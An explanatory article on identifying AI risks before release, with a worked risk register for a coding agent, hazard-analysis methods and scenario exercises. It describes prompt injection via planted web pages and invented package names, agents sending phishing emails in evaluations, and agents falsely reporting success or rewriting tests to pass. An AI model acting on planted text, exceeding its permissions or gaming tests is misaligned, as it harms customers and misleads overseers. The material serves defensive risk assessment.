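# Identifying AI risks in advance, and the problem of harms that safeguards prevent

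## What risk identification is and where it stands in AI practice

Risk identification is the step in risk management at which people find and record what could go wrong. It comes before anyone estimates how likely a harm is or decides whether to accept it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have long done this routinely. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), regulators and outside experts now do it too, especially before a new system is released. A risk review is the whole process of listing and ranking a system's risks. Its assessors are the people who take part, whether or not they work for the developer.

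### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its current list of terms, ISO 31073:2022, defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". India has adopted the list unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). The list defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Safety engineers define risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems, uses the narrower definition, which is also the useful one here.

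The remaining terms are easier to understand with an example. Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent, a program built around a language model. When a customer asks it to fix a bug, the agent browses the internet for whatever it needs and then changes files in the customer's code repository, which stores a project's files and their history.

A *hazard* is a property, condition or state, such as high voltage, that can cause harm once something activates it. The coding agent is hazardous because it reads pages written by strangers, cannot reliably tell their words from its user's instructions, and can alter files. An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. Here, the agent opens a page where someone has planted a command, and acts on it. Under the ISO definition, an event can also be something expected that fails to happen, such as a code reviewer not looking. The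 hazard is present whenever the agent is in use, even if the event never happens. The *consequence* is the outcome, which in this case is that hostile code runs on the customer's machines.

A *safeguard*, which ISO calls a control, is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk. According to a note to the ISO definition, controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after treatment, and *inherent risk* is the level before any safeguard applies. ISO 31073 has no entry for inherent risk or for the *risk register*, the written list in which assessors record what they have found. Both terms come from practice. Ziosi and colleagues want a register to record not only the risks but also the scope and assumptions behind them, the methods used to identify them, and how the entries changed between versions.

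### From identification to evaluation

Risk identification is the second of five steps in risk management. In the first, planning, an organisation sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification produces a list of risks. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria, and mitigation reduces the risks that don't meet them. The criteria can be very precise in older industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

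Below is a full register entry for the coding agent. All its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | CA-07, version 2. Version 1 covered web pages only; version 2 adds the documentation of software packages. |
| Scope | The agent as customers will receive it: language model, web browser, write access to one repository. |
| Assumptions | Customers run 1 million tasks a month. One task in 100,000 leads the agent to planted text. |
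| Method of identification | A what-if workshop with two security engineers and one customer, then a search of public incident databases. |
| Hazard | The agent reads strangers' text, cannot reliably separate it from its user's instructions, and can change files. |
| Event | The agent acts on planted text and adds a hostile software package to the repository. |
| Consequence | The package runs on the customer's machines, copies passwords, and may spread to the customer's own users. |
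| Inherent risk | 10 encounters a month, of which the agent acts on 1 in 5: 2 hostile changes a month. Severity: high. |
| Safeguards | An automatic check of every new package; review by the customer's engineer before a change takes effect. |
| Evidence for the safeguards | In trials, check and review together missed 1 hostile change in 20. No record from real use. |
| Residual risk | 2 × 1/20 = 0.1 a month, or 1.2 a year. Severity: still high. |
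| Evaluation | The developer tolerates at most 1 a year. Not acceptable. |
| Action | Require the user's explicit approval for any new package, then estimate again before release. |
| Owner | Head of the agent product, who can delay the release. |

Identification supplies the hazard, the event, the consequence and a first list of safeguards. Analysis adds the numbers, and evaluation determines whether the risk is acceptable. The owner's row matters because ISO requires a risk owner to have both accountability and authority, and someone who answers for a risk but can't delay a release lacks the authority.

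Now suppose that nobody at the workshop had thought of planted text. The register might still have contained a careful entry on ordinary programming errors. Analysts could have measured the agent's error rate to three decimal places, and the measurement would have told them nothing about hostile web pages. With p for the probability of a risk and s for its severity, the position is:

total expected harm = Σ p·s over the listed risks + Σ p·s over the unlisted risks

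Analysis improves the estimate only for the risks that assessors have listed. Suppose the agent has five risks, each with an expected cost to customers of $1 million a year. The assessors list four of them and find safeguards that halve each one. Their register shows a residual risk of $2 million a year, but the true figure is $3 million, and no further work on the four will close the gap. Omitting a risk has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, but it is worse in one respect, because a colleague can see a written zero and dispute it.

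There are two apparent exceptions. Testers sometimes find a danger that nobody had listed, but they then have to go back and add it to the list, so the repair still happens at the first step. A safeguard may also happen to stop a harm that its designers never considered. For example, the package check in CA-07 would catch some hostile packages however they arrived. This protection is accidental, and the developer cannot say how much of it there is. ISO's definition of residual risk includes a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk.

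### Who identifies AI risks, and under what duty

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. By the report's count, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable.

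The companies look for a fairly narrow range of risk sources. Ziosi and colleagues found that many of the 2025 frameworks they studied focus on capabilities (what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon or automate AI research) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as undermine safeguards). These frameworks deal less systematically with affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do) and the setting in which customers use it. This is a serious gap for the coding agent. The same language model in a plain chat window could not touch anybody's files, and a test of its programming skill would not reveal CA-07.

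In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, offers one voluntary way to comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may demonstrate compliance by other means, but the Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the EU's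 amendments of July 2026 mainly postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

The relevant text is Commitment 2 of the Code's safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must treat four risks as identified from the outset:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to bring about;
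- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model makes possible;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also search for other risks. They list candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. They draw on literature, forecasts, incidents and near misses involving the model or similar ones, and information from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. They then examine the nature and sources of each candidate and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must, among other things, be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread at scale. Signatories write scenarios of how each systemic risk might come about. An appendix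 lists 37 possible sources of risk, including access to tools and the level of human oversight, so an assessor who worked through it would at least have reason to ask about the coding agent's browser and write access.

Incidents with similar models can be a rich source of risks to list. In July 2026, agents in cyber evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes the worst of them, in which an agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This happened without a planted web page, so the coding agent's register needs a second entry, for harm that begins with the agent's own choice of means. Such harm is also possible in ordinary programming jobs, but its frequency there can't be inferred from these runs, which tested hacking ability.

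The Code's requirement to assess the four named risks is easier to enforce than its requirement to look for others, because a regulator can check whether a provider assessed cyber offence but can hardly check whether it thought hard enough about everything else. Nearly all the later steps in the Code depend on which risks the provider identifies. Signatories analyse "each identified systemic risk" and set acceptance criteria for each one, so the Code requires almost nothing further about a risk the provider never thought of. Signatories must also judge the overall systemic risk and keep monitoring a model after release, and this monitoring may reveal a missed risk, though late.

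Enforcement has so far focused on matters other than risk identification. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and lists the subjects of the safety requests as security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives guidance on the four roles that signatories must assign within their companies: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The last row of CA-07 fills only one of these roles.

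California's law is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Unlike the European list, the definition does not include manipulation.

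The main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The legislature chose the harms but left developers to decide, and explain, how they check for them.

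Most of the coding agent's risk register would fall outside both regimes. The theft of one customer's passwords is neither a systemic risk as the Code defines it nor a catastrophe as California does. CA-07 would matter to a regulator only if a hostile package could spread from one customer to thousands of others, and the developer can find out whether that is possible only by writing the entry and following it through. Both sets of rules leave the developer to decide how hard to look for smaller risks.

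Even a conscientious developer faces two difficulties. First, a risk register lists only the risks that people thought of, and it doesn't show which ones they missed. Second, a safeguard that works removes the evidence that it was needed. If the developer keeps the agent away from unfamiliar websites, the agent won't download a hostile package from one, and the logs will look the same as if nobody had planted any.

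## Searching an AI system part by part

Engineers write down what a system consists of and ask the same questions about each item, including dull items that nobody would otherwise mention, so that they don't have to rely on a good discussion to bring up every hazard. Their methods differ mainly in what goes on the list, which may be the system's functions, its parts, the events around a failure, or the commands by which people and machines control one another.

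### Functions and guidewords

In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), analysts state what each function of a system should do, then combine that statement with a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "other than". Each combination describes a possible deviation, and the analysts look for its causes and consequences. The method developed in chemical plants, where "no flow" in a pipe or "more pressure" in a tank has a definite meaning.

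One function of the coding agent in CA-07 is to change whichever files contain the bug. Six guidewords give six deviations:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent changes nothing but reports success. | The customer ships the bug. |
| More | It also rewrites the automated tests so that they pass. | Later errors go unnoticed. |
| Part of | It repairs one of two copies of the faulty code. | The bug returns in rare cases. |
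| As well as | It fixes the bug and adds a package that a web page told it to add. | Hostile code runs (CA-07). |
| Other than | It obeys the web page instead of the user and deletes files. | The customer loses work. |
| Late | It saves its fix over changes that a colleague has made in the meantime. | The colleague's work disappears. |

The developer already had the fourth row, but the other five are missing from CA-07. The method is appealing because finding them takes little imagination.

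HAZOP is weaker at finding harms that occur when the system does exactly what its designers intended. If a customer asks for a program that steals passwords and the agent writes a good one, no guideword leads to that harm unless the analysts had made refusing such requests part of the intended function. HAZOP can also miss harms that arise across many runs when no single run deviates from what was intended. For example, a thousand customers' agents might all choose the same obscure package, which would give its one maintainer a way into a thousand companies.

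*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) sets HAZOP aside because it needs well-defined steps with a clear design intent and does not suit adversaries. That judgment seems slightly too harsh for the coding agent, since the guideword "as well as" led straight to the planted text. But the guideword does not indicate what the attacker will try once the developer has blocked the first trick.

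The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is looser than HAZOP. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a group asks "what if" questions under broad prompts such as timing or amount. Under "amount", somebody might ask what happens if the agent's change is too long for the engineer to read. This question concerns a safeguard, so analysts who apply HAZOP only to the agent's own functions could easily miss it. SWIFT is quicker than HAZOP, but its results depend more on who takes part.

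*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes adapting the guidewords themselves. Under the proposal, people who make safety decisions would have to show that they understand the system. In one exercise, they would have 90 minutes, without automated help, to find new objections to the safety case using the guidewords "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". "Assumed" would suit CA-07, because the developer assumes that customers leave the package check switched on.

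### Parts, causes and chains of events

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) examines a system's parts rather than its functions. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up method in which analysts list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They also record causes and existing safeguards, and usually score the failures so they can be ranked.

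The coding agent's package check suits this method. The check may pass a new hostile package because its list is out of date, or it may run out of time and let a package through by default. People focused on the language model could easily overlook both failures. But the entry for the language model itself is nearly useless, because its failure mode would be "produces the wrong text" and its effect would be "almost anything". One alternative is to analyse how developers build the model. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a 2025 version of FMEA that covers the steps of a machine-learning pipeline.

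FMEA also deals with one failure at a time, but failures in agents tend to spread. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) drew on 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 widely used repositories, analyzed 385 faults by hand, and found that failures rarely stayed within a single component. The sample contains only problems that developers noticed and dealt with, so it can't show how unnoticed ones behave.

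A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a harm back to its causes. Analysts put the harm at the top and break it down with "and" and "or" until they reach basic events, such as the failure of one component. Real trees can be large. The 126 in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle fault trees, average 140 nodes each. A very small one for CA-07 would be:

hostile package runs = (agent obeys planted text OR agent invents a package name that an attacker has registered) AND check misses it AND engineer approves it

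The second cause is new. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait. CA-07 covers only planted text, which leads to 2 hostile changes a month. Suppose that invented names add another 0.5, that the check misses 1 hostile package in 5, and that the engineer misses 1 in 4 of those that remain. (These figures are invented too, but they agree with the register's combined miss rate of 1 in 20.)

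2.5 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.125 a month, or 1.5 a year

The register had 1.2 a year. The calculation also depends on the engineer reading as carefully in daily work as in the trials. If engineers treat a pass from the check as proof of safety and approve everything, the last factor becomes 1 and the result rises to 6 a year. A fault tree makes this assumption easy to see if somebody asks whether the two safeguards are independent. But it finds only causes of the harm at the top, so another harm, such as deleted files, would need a separate tree, and people can draw trees only for harms they have thought of.

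A fishbone diagram is a simpler version without the logic. The harm is the fish's head, broad categories of cause are its bones, and analysts keep asking "why?" along each bone. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, give the example of a failed aircraft tyre. Under "machinery", the analysts find that the tyres were mismatched because an old one had been replaced with a newer version. For the coding agent, the category "management" might lead someone to ask why one engineer has forty changes to approve in one morning. Koessler and Schuett note that analysts who leave out a category miss all the causes in it, and that asking "why?" may reveal nothing new about a problem people have already studied for a long time.

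An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward, branching at each point where things could go either way. Of the 10 encounters a month in CA-07, the agent ignores the planted text in 8, the check stops 1.6, the engineer stops 0.3, and 0.1 gets through. The next branch would be whether anyone finds and removes the package afterwards, but CA-07 has no safeguard for that. An event tree covers only harms that begin with its first failure. Koessler and Schuett think fault and event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, because the trees reduce interacting causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains.

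### Commands that are unsafe although nothing has failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant for accidents that happen even though every part works. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of controllers, which can be people, teams or programs, showing the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains that they consider four possibilities for every command: it isn't given, it's given and does harm, it's given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could happen.

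In the coding agent's case, the user instructs the agent, the agent changes files, the check passes or blocks packages, and the engineer approves or rejects the change. Here are the four possibilities for the engineer's approval:

| Possibility | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | An urgent security fix waits a week because nobody approves it. |
| Given, with harm | The engineer approves a hostile package because the check passed it. |
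| Wrong time or order | The customer's automated tests install and run the package before the engineer sees the change. |
| Wrong duration | Approval of one version also covers later versions, and one of those is hostile. |

The third row is the most worrying because many software teams run automated tests on every proposed change, and the tests have to install whatever the change requires. Hostile code would therefore run before the engineer reviewed the change, however careful the review. The remedy planned in CA-07, explicit approval for any new package, would also fail if the approval came after the tests.

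Neither the FMEA nor the fault tree above would have revealed this, because the tests, the engineer and the approval all work as intended. A HAZOP might have, if someone had applied the guide word "late" to the review. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes more generally how losses can occur while every component in a control loop is operating properly. According to the paper, errors of timing and duration are likely to be especially hard to handle, since an AI system can act much faster than the people who oversee it.

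STPA can miss risks too. Analysts who leave the package's maintainer out of the diagram won't ask what that person can do, and analysts may never consider a loss missing from their first list. The method also produces long tables without probabilities, so it doesn't show which unsafe actions deserve attention first.

### Trials on language models

Researchers who tried these methods on language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly chose STPA. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the treatment.

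To find such hazards in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, write down what each person values, and turn each value into a loss. For privacy, the loss is a leak of private information. They derive requirements from the losses, then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce, such as that no email may contain data private to someone other than its recipient. They then build a formal model of the system and have a program search all sequences of actions up to a fixed length. The program finds leaks without the rules but none with them. This is a stronger result than a test on a few examples, but it applies to a simplified model, and in practice the rules work only if somebody has correctly labelled the private data.

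Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent that a frontier developer uses internally. They had no access to a real company, so they modelled a typical one from public documents and assumed that it had logging, restricted environments and human review. Their analysis lists six losses and eight hazards, including safeguards that no longer match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use.

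Carlucci and colleagues also took a related method, meant for early design documents, and applied it to published safety frameworks and laws. They found about 50 issues of completeness and consistency. The documents named nobody to carry out four control actions, including pausing a system and reporting incidents. They also named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody with a matching power to reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that a company may well have such people without saying so. They also expect that other analysts would draw a different diagram and find different hazards.

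*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the language model and reports released with validation errors. Both arise in the software around the model, so training the model better would not fix them.

Mylius applied STPA to an internal research agent and found causes of harm that an unstructured analysis might miss, though he compared his results with a published safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive. He also reports on a pilot at Google that concerned the reliability of its services, not AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

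These trials show that STPA can produce specific and plausible hazards for AI systems with modest resources. They don't show that it finds more than other methods would. To test that, researchers would have to give the same system to several teams, each using a different method. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that it may find different causes instead.

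Koessler and Schuett's choice of techniques helps explain why HAZOP and FMEA get less attention in this field. They collected more than 100 techniques, first from an international standard and then from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped those that don't account for rare disasters or apply only to business risks, and many that engineers had developed for hardware reliability. The ten that remained include the fishbone method and STPA, but not HAZOP, FMEA or stand-alone fault trees. But their criteria were for catastrophic risks. A developer worried about deleted files and stolen passwords has less reason to discard the older methods, and can complete a HAZOP in an afternoon.

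### Lists of known risks

Assessors can also start from risks that others have already identified. The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024, collects risks from published frameworks. Its first version held 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The repository sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security. It also sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after deployment.

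The causal categories can serve as rough guidewords. In CA-07, a person causes harm on purpose after release. If the harm were accidental instead, a well-meaning author's web page might recommend an old package with a known security hole. If the person acted before release instead, an attacker might plant text in the model's training data.

Gaps in a classification can also point to overlooked risks. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid by researchers at Google DeepMind that pairs the technical sources of a model's unwanted goals with the paths by which these goals could lead to catastrophe. For some combinations, the researchers knew of no published scenario. An assessor can then ask whether such a combination is impossible or just unexamined.

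But a collection of published risks cannot contain one that nobody has published, and its entries are necessarily general. CA-07 fits under privacy and security, but nobody reading a heading that broad would think to check the order in which the customer runs tests and approves changes. Koessler and Schuett warn that any taxonomy will most likely miss some risks, and they advise companies to keep at least two complementary ones. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they also warn that a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking. An assessor who has filled in all seven domains will be tempted to stop because the document looks finished.

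Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use a classification to generate hazards. Probabilistic risk assessment is the method by which nuclear engineers estimate how likely each sequence of events is to damage a reactor's core. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues replace the list of components with an "aspect-oriented" analysis, which indexes hazards under four headings. The coding agent might have these entries:

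- capability: writing working software;
- domain knowledge: how programmers distribute and install packages;
- affordance: write access to one repository;
- impact domain: the security of the customer's computers.

Assessors look for related hazards by changing part of one they have already identified, such as what the agent is permitted to do. If it could publish software packages, for example, its mistakes could reach companies that have never used it. Assessors then trace the path between system and harm, both forward from the system and backward from the harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their assumptions.

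This method suits a language model much better than FMEA does, because assessors don't have to say which part of the model would fail. But 20 entries under each of the four headings produce 160,000 combinations, so assessors can examine only a sample. A serious hazard may be among the combinations they don't examine, or may not fit under the headings at all. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can provide complete guarantees of safety.

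### Whether anyone can list the parts

HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees all require someone to specify in advance what a system's parts are or what they are for. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this approach fails for modern AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts, and an AI system may also develop ways of failing that its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues likewise point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers "grow" models from data and computing power and have no complete blueprint of the result.

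Functions are no easier to list. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots, criticises automated hazard analyses that start from a fixed set of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". People give a robot open-ended instructions, and what it does depends on the request. Doshi and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents for narrow tasks, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything.

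Touzet and colleagues nevertheless maintain that analysts can adapt fault trees, event trees, FMEA and STPA to advanced AI, as long as they link the resulting scenarios to estimates of likelihood and harm and keep both up to date. The work of Carlucci and colleagues supports them on one point, which is that the reviewers, monitors and company policies around a model have identifiable functions even if the model's internal workings are not understood.

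The reply is mostly convincing for the coding agent. Nobody can list the tasks that customers will give it, but it can affect their files only by writing to the repository, and strangers can influence it mainly through the pages it reads. Analysts can therefore apply every guideword to reading and writing without knowing the tasks in advance.

This gets harder as the tools become more general. An agent that can run any command on a computer effectively has one function, "do something", so "other than" that function is not a useful deviation to consider. A developer that sells a bare model to other companies has an even harder task because it doesn't know which tools they will attach. It can analyse a few likely products, but each new product needs a new diagram, and often another company has to draw it.

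## Scenario analysis

Scenario analysis means writing several accounts of how a product might go wrong, each describing a possible sequence of events, and examining them for harms. Assessors can use it even when they can't diagram every product or list all of a system's parts. It can also trace harms beyond the software to the companies and governments that have to deal with them.

### Scenarios, forecasts and threat models

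A forecast gives the probability of an outcome by some date. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance that the coding agent will install a hostile package at more than 100 companies before the end of 2027. A scenario describes how that could happen. It doesn't include a probability, and its author may think it quite unlikely.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a particular harm, what they would need, and how they would do it. CA-07 contains most of a threat model. An attacker who can publish a web page wants to run code on customers' machines, and does so by planting text that an agent obeys. A scenario puts a threat model into a particular setting where other people are also acting.

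*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) builds a scenario from a threat model by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. In the threat model, few people both want to use a biological or chemical weapon and know how to make one, but an AI system could teach those who have the intent and lack the knowledge. In the scenario, a terrorist designs a nerve agent with an AI system's help and spreads it in the New York subway on a winter morning, exposing 5,000 passengers. The threat model applies to any city, while the scenario is specific enough for an analyst to estimate the loss from the number of passengers and to consider responses such as stopping the trains.

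Developers' threat models have large gaps. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Shevlane and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, called it difficult to anticipate all the plausible pathways to extreme risk. Carpenter and colleagues think it is impossible.

### Writing a scenario

In the usual procedure described by Koessler and Schuett, assessors start with a small number of driving forces, meaning events or trends that will shape the outcome. They combine these in every consistent way and write a story for each combination. They then discuss what risks each scenario would create or make worse.

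For the coding agent, one driving force might be how closely customers' engineers read its changes. Another might be how often it picks the same package for different customers. Together they give four scenarios:

| | Engineers read every change | Engineers approve most changes unread |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks varied packages | Engineers catch most hostile packages | Thieves rob one customer at a time |
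| Agent picks the same few packages | Many customers share a weakness, but some engineer may notice it | One hostile package reaches many customers at once |

Here is a short scenario for the last cell:

> In March a volunteer publishes a free package that handles time zones. It works well and a popular blog recommends it, so the agent finds the blog and installs the package whenever a customer reports a bug with dates. By July 900 companies use it. The volunteer, tired of unpaid work, hands the project to a stranger who has been helpful for months. On a Friday evening in August the stranger releases a version that copies passwords. The automatic check compares packages against a list of hostile ones, which doesn't include this one. Nobody reads the change, because everyone approved the package in the spring. At nine o'clock an engineer in Lisbon notices odd network traffic and writes to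 the support address of the agent's developer. The developer doesn't know which customers have the package, the only person who could stop the agent from installing it is on a plane, and by Monday the passwords are for sale.

In this story, nobody planted a command and the agent did what its users wanted, so CA-07 doesn't cover it. The next step is to find points where somebody could have acted differently. The developer could have watched for packages that its agent installs unusually often. Customers' approvals could have lapsed when the package changed owners. On Friday night, a record of who had installed what would have let the developer warn 900 companies, if somebody on duty had the authority to do it. The event tree for CA-07 had already shown that there was no safeguard after installation, but not what the safeguard should be.

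Assessors can also begin with an emergency and work forward. Koessler and Schuett suggest a leaked model, a model that "escapes" onto the internet, or a test showing that a model is highly aware of its situation. After the workshop, if events keep following one of the scenarios, assessors can treat that as a warning.

The method gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. Koessler and Schuett also note that there is little evidence that scenarios written this way occur. This would be a serious criticism of a forecast, but it matters less for the time-zone story, which is useful if it leads the developer to appoint a duty officer.

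### Government scenarios and a role-play

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies this method to a whole country. To develop the original scenarios in 2023, the office worked with more than 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", such as how capable AI would become and how far nations would cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against the others and discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

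The 2026 edition adds a sixth uncertainty, the displacement of workers, and scores each one from 1 to 5. It has five rewritten scenarios:

- *Slow Burn*: progress slows, and organisations give AI limited access and autonomy.
- *Open Frontier*: progress slows, but freely available models nearly catch up with the best, and malicious use spreads.
- *Augmented Growth*: AI can do most tasks of a remote worker, but people stay involved in most of them.
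- *Transformation Economy*: AI has similar abilities, and companies remove people from most tasks.
- *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems conceal goals of their own.

The office gives no likelihoods for the scenarios and stresses that they are not predictions. Officials are meant to ask how a policy would fare in each scenario, and a developer can do the same with a safeguard. In *Slow Burn*, many office workers manage several agents and check on them only periodically, so the engineer's review in CA-07 would already be weak. In *Transformation Economy*, the review would probably be gone, and the fault tree's figure of 6 hostile packages a year would apply.

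Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the scenarios cover very few of them. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more widely, although law, cost or mistrust could prevent that. A risk that arises only when AI is very capable but little used would be hard to find with these scenarios.

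The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has also published five scenarios, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG's *The future of AI* says that the scenarios were meant to be thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible. CFG began with a systematic procedure and then relied on its staff's assessment and outside feedback. Neither set is a sample of likely futures, so if mass unemployment occurred in two scenarios out of five, that would not mean its probability is 40%.

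People can also act out a scenario, so that no single author decides what everybody does. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise at RAND, a research organisation, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024). Teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that the same teams might later have thought of a deadlier weapon or a better way to use the model. AI systems have also changed since the exercise, and according to the Government Office for Science, they crossed critical thresholds for severe misuse in 2025.

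### Separating the narrators from the underwriters

None of these exercises produces a number that a developer or regulator could compare with the cost of a safeguard. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to get one, called dark speculation. They divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Speculation moves events from the third class to the second before they happen. They assume that nobody forgets an event once it is on record.

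Their model is an exercise used in American terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government sends insurers a detailed scenario of a fictional attack. In the example the paper reproduces, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario gives the size of the bomb, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods downwind. Each insurer then estimates what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

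For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one detailed narrative of a catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, estimates how probable the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
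4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the narrative and the revised estimates.
6. It writes a new narrative, and the process repeats.

A narrative has to state who acts, including machines and nature, what they do, in what order and in what circumstances. Human experts or AI models can write it. Carpenter and colleagues also want narratives to include a point at which a different action would have prevented the loss. In the subway story, a rule might require security agencies to check laboratories and consider warning transit systems as soon as anyone asks an AI system for such a molecule.

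The insurance precedent supports only half of this, the estimate of losses. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, and they can look up which buildings and workers they cover near a given street corner. They have no comparable record of how often terrorists attack with radioactive bombs. Underwriters of an AI catastrophe would have to estimate both its frequency and its losses, usually without a list of buildings to work from.

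### What an analyst loses by not speculating

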